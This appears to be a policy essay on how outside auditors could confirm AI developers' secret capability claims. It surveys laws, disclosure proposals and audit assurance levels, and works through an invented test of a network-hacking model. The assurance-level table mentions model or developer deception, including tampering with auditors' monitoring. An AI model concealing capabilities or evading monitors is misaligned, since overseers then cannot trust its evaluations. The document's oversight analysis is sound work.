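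Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September, and in early December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

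The companies have promised to hire auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The published commitments also don't specify what auditors must be allowed to see, whether they will test models or only read documents, or whether their findings will be made public. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow, confidential review.

The accord could still be useful. All six companies will have to find an auditor and agree on terms at about the same time, so evaluators can compare offers, and a company that insists on unusually strict secrecy may have to explain why its competitors didn't. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the few experienced evaluators may not be able to take on all six at once, so some of the work may go to firms with expertise in auditing but little knowledge of AI.

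### What the law requires

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, imposes its most extensive requirements on developers that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by reporting that none were.

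The law also applies to models that the public can't use. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office therefore gets some information about withheld models, but not the evidence behind the summary or the models themselves.

Under SB 53, a developer can redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These rules give investigators something to check a suspicious claim against later, but they don't help readers tell whether the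 claim is true when it is published.

Illinois has gone further with a law, SB 315. MINT Research writes that access for outside auditors is becoming a legal obligation, and that AVERI endorsed the bill. AVERI had argued in its founding framework that a credible audit depends on deep, secure access to non-public information.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about how outsiders should test. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. For checks after release, signatories must also provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought.

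Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, and can redact it only where national security law requires them to. Any version they publish can be a summary that leaves out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. European officials may therefore know far more about a withheld capability than the public does, and be well placed to contradict a false claim if they choose to.

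The code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. Best practice depends partly on what companies already do, so if they all give evaluators little access, each can cite the others as evidence that this is normal.

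## How could a confirmation system be built to resist these failures?

Several groups have proposed ways for AI developers to share secret information about what their models can do. Most aim to warn people who can act on the information. Only one, frontier AI auditing, aims mainly to check whether a developer's claims are true.

### Proposals for passing on a warning

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) adapts methods from software security to dual-use AI capabilities, which could help attackers or defenders. Whoever finds such a capability, usually the developer, would send the evidence to a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would pass serious cases to agencies and companies that could prepare a defence.

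In the paper's main example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA verifies the finding, and federal agencies then use the model to look for flaws that need fixing. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. The government would have confirmed the developer's claim, but the public wouldn't hear about it. The paper assumes that good tests exist, so it doesn't explain how CISA would verify the claim.

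The US has since adopted parts of this. By May 2026 five major American developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws, so a developer could send it the flaws a model found but would need another channel to report what the model can do.

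*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who should receive which information. Governments would get everything, including details of how the developer trained the model. Rival developers and independent experts would get only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would discourage free-riding. Developers could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

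This system would confirm very little, because each developer writes its own report. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a report might be wrong or incomplete, and suggest legal penalties and approved auditors as remedies. The system would also give rivals and experts the evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws, so many people would know the secret.

The industry now has a narrower version. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it is an industry-funded non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as hacking. Only members receive this information, so the agreement leaves out the governments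 and independent experts that Kolt and colleagues wanted to include.

The members have used the agreement, but Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 gives only vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols as examples of what they shared. It doesn't describe any company telling the others about a dangerous capability. The Forum planned to try sharing with other developers next. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) says that a developer may brief a government informally about a new capability. That would be quick, but it might leave no record to compare with what the company later tells the public.

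### Proposals for checking the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a company's secret information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Every audit would state how confident readers can be in the result, using one of four assurance levels. These are different from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues defined.

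| Level | Length | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that need skilled elicitation |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
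| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready to use. Brundage and colleagues hoped AAL-2 would follow by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. AAL-1 could be enough to confirm that a model has a particular capability, but ruling out a stronger model hidden elsewhere in the company would take AAL-3 or AAL-4.

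Companies and lawmakers have embraced audits faster than they have worked out the details. Six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December, and Illinois requires audits under SB 315. A federal bill, GAAIA, would go further by having CAISI license the auditors, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough and whether it follows its own rules, but the draft wouldn't require the company to follow their advice.

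Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, also proposed an industry standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would have federal oversight, get most of its money from industry, and eventually write tests that developers hadn't seen. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Later, they could release a model in the US only if it had passed.

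OpenAI confirmed in September that it was developing such a body with other leading companies, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The federal version had stalled, however. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies now plan to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027.

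*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same report (李, 2026), adds that the authority would accredit auditors and set rules for reporting incidents. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself. If it doesn't, it would help confirm claims mainly by deciding who is qualified to check them, which would give the companies that founded it influence over their own checkers. Hassabis's review also depends on a planned release, so a developer that kept its model entirely to itself might never have to submit it.

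### Testing an invented claim

Suppose Example Labs, an invented company, says its unreleased model can break into a defended company network unaided. This claim goes further than AISI's Zero Energy result, because nobody was defending the network in that case.

Example Labs starts by writing down exactly what its claim means. "Unaided" means that nobody helps the model after an attempt begins, and "defended" means that a professional security team is watching. The model must start from the internet without a password and take over the server that controls everyone's logins. The company adds its own test records and a fingerprint of the model to the document, pads it with random data, and publishes a hash of the result. A public register lists the hash and the date when a test result is due. The company then can't quietly change the claim after a bad test, and readers will notice if the test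 result never appears.

The operator of the register then draws two teams at random from a pool of accredited checkers. If two of six accredited teams favoured Example Labs, the draw would select both only one time in 15, whereas the company would pick them every time if it could choose. Every large developer has to contribute to a fund that pays the teams, so Example Labs doesn't pay its checkers directly and its rivals can't leave the cost to it. Similar rules made pollution audits in Gujarat much more accurate.

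The teams test the model at Example Labs' offices, so it never leaves the company's computers. They bring three networks that the company has never seen and run them on their own machines. Working on site also helps them rule out the possibility that human hackers are secretly doing the model's work. The teams start each attempt themselves and watch every connection to the computers that run the model.

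The company could still learn about the networks from what its model reads. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on such material without the auditors' consent. The teams can't be sure that Example Labs keeps this promise, so they should retire the networks afterwards. Retiring them is expensive, but the fund spreads the cost.

Everyone agrees on the pass mark, here four successes in 12, before the first attempt. A model that succeeded half the time would pass about 93% of such tests, while one that succeeded 10% of the time would pass about 3%. These figures assume the attempts are independent, which won't be quite true of several attempts on the same network.

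Few people need to know the whole secret. The people who build the networks don't need to see how the model attacks them, and those who write the public statement need only the results, costs and conditions. Only two observers from each team read the full records, on computers that can't transmit them. If each person who saw the records had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak would be about 4% with four observers and 18% with 20 people. The teams report any new flaws privately to the software's makers.

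The contract also settles the form of the public statement. The teams can announce that they confirmed the claim, didn't confirm it or couldn't test it. Example Labs may correct factual errors and ask an arbitrator to remove a dangerous detail, but it can't stop publication. If the arbitrator removes anything, the teams must tell readers what kind of information is missing.

Each team signs its own verdict, and any member can record a disagreement. The teams publish the number of dissenters even if the reasons have to stay secret, much as the biosecurity board did with its vote on Fouchier's H5N1 paper. The full reasons go to the body that accredits the teams. Brundage's earlier essay, *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, also suggested rewards for people who expose false claims. An employee could collect one for revealing that the company had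 given the auditors a different model from the one it described.

The confirmation expires after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model substantially. Later events can't undo a success, but defences improve, so an old result is weaker evidence about today's networks. A failure goes out of date faster, because elicitation keeps improving. A new test needs new networks and newly drawn checkers.

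Example Labs should publish the original document once makers have patched the flaws and attackers can already get a comparable model. Readers can then check it against the hash. If the company refuses, the teams can release an encrypted copy. Three organisations each hold part of the key, and any two can open the copy together.

### What the checkers might publish

> Example Labs claims that its unreleased model, version 7.2, can break into a defended company network without human help. Two teams that Example Labs did not choose tested this claim from 1 to 26 March 2027, and both confirm it. The model attacked three networks that Example Labs had never seen. It started from the internet with no passwords, and a professional security team watched each network. The model's safeguards were off, and nobody helped it during an attempt. It took control of the network in 7 of 12 attempts; we had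 agreed beforehand to require at least four. Each attempt cost less than $10,000. The networks resembled those of a company with 200 employees, and we did not test larger ones. One of our eight members believes that the defenders were less experienced than those at a typical bank. We have told the software's makers about the flaws that the model used. This statement leaves out those flaws, the model's tools and its instructions. A fund supported by 11 developers, including Example Labs, paid for this work. This confirmation expires on 26 September 2027.

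Seven successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 85%, so the result doesn't establish that the model succeeds 58% of the time.

An attacker who reads the statement learns that a model can do this, that it often fails, and that an attempt costs less than $10,000. The cost is probably the most useful part, because a criminal group with a similar model learns that it can afford to try. Banks also need the cost to judge how many attackers could pay for an attempt, so giving only an upper limit is a reasonable compromise.

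The statement also gives the dates of the test. An attacker could look for unusual security patches released soon afterwards and work out which flaws the model had used. The teams could remove most of this risk by waiting to publish the statement until users have had time to install the patches.

The teams could also publish whether most of the successful attacks began with an unknown flaw or a careless setting. This would help network owners decide what to fix first, but it would also help attackers decide what to try first. The teams could instead tell network owners privately, but many more people would then know part of the secret.

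### Where the remedies conflict

Most of the steps that protect against one failure make another problem worse:

| Step | Mainly protects against | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public register and hash | Capture | Draws attention to the claim |
| Random choice of checkers | Capture | May select a team with less relevant experience |
| Shared fund | Free-riding and capture | Large contributors may try to influence who joins the pool |
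| Testing at the developer's offices | Leaking | Lets the company watch the checkers |
| Unseen tasks | Capture, by keeping the developer from shaping the test | Takes months of work |
| Splitting the details | Leaking | Makes it harder for anyone to notice a deception |
| Agreed form of statement | Capture and leaking | Leaves less room to report a surprise |
| Recorded dissent | Capture | The reasons may reveal part of the secret |
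| Expiry and re-testing | Capture, by denying the developer permanent use of an old result | Shows the secret to more people each time |
| Later release of the evidence | Capture | Helps attackers if it happens too soon |

The number of checking teams is the hardest choice. A small circle leaks less but is easier to capture, while several teams resist capture but leak more. Suppose each team has five people who know the secret, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, and each team has an independent 30% chance of being under the developer's influence:

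| Teams | Chance of a leak | Chance that the developer influences every team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 9% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

If a leak would do as much harm as the capture of every team, three teams give the lowest expected harm. Two teams are best if a leak would be three times as bad, and one is best if it would be ten times as bad. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that the best number of teams depends on the claim. An exploit that works on every phone may justify using fewer teams than a general claim about hacking ability.

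Letting the second team see less could ease the conflict. The team could repeat three of the 12 attempts, chosen at random, with only two people reading the records. That would catch a first team that invented its results, but it might miss a subtler bias, such as choosing weak defenders for all three networks.

To prevent free-riding, Kolt and colleagues would send information only to developers that contribute, which is fair among companies that can all do so. But if the checkers applied the same rule to warnings, a hospital that contributed nothing would stay exposed. It therefore makes sense to charge developers for shared tests and give warnings to defenders for free.

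### Objections

The first objection, from Gidney, is that announcing a secret gives others a reason to look for it and confidence that they can find it. Confirmation makes this worse, because a result that convinces a bank can also convince a rival deciding whether to build a similar model.

When the developer has already announced the claim, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, much of the damage is done. For an unannounced capability, the teams could tell defenders first and the public later. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* offers a sensible test for how long to wait. Secrecy gives defenders time only until attackers know about the capability and can get a model that has it. After that, it mainly keeps the public uninformed. The objection remains strong for a single surprising trick, such as a new attack on a cipher.

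Developers can also refuse to take part. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Suppose readers think a claim is 30% likely to be true, and expect 80% of companies with true claims to accept a check, but only 20% of those with false ones. A refusal should then lower their estimate to about 10%. But many companies with true claims might refuse in order to protect trade secrets, in which case readers could infer much less from a refusal.

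Public pressure also does nothing about a company that never makes a claim. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour, and that companies should have to fix the problems testers find. Only a law could reliably open a secret model to inspection. In November a British parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed the lack of legal powers to access models as one gap. Without such a law, the procedure can still work for developers that want to be believed, which is probably most of those that make a dramatic claim.

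Governments will also insist on getting access first, as the White House did when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI. Early access under the June order is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray warns that companies may come to feel obliged to grant it. A government that gets access to a secret capability first could use it for spying or press the company to delay the public check.

The procedure can't prevent this, but it can make a delay visible. The register could allow the government 30 days before the independent tests begin, without moving the date when a result is due. If officials then blocked the tests, the teams would announce on the due date that they couldn't test the claim. They might not be allowed to explain why, but readers would know not to treat the claim as confirmed.
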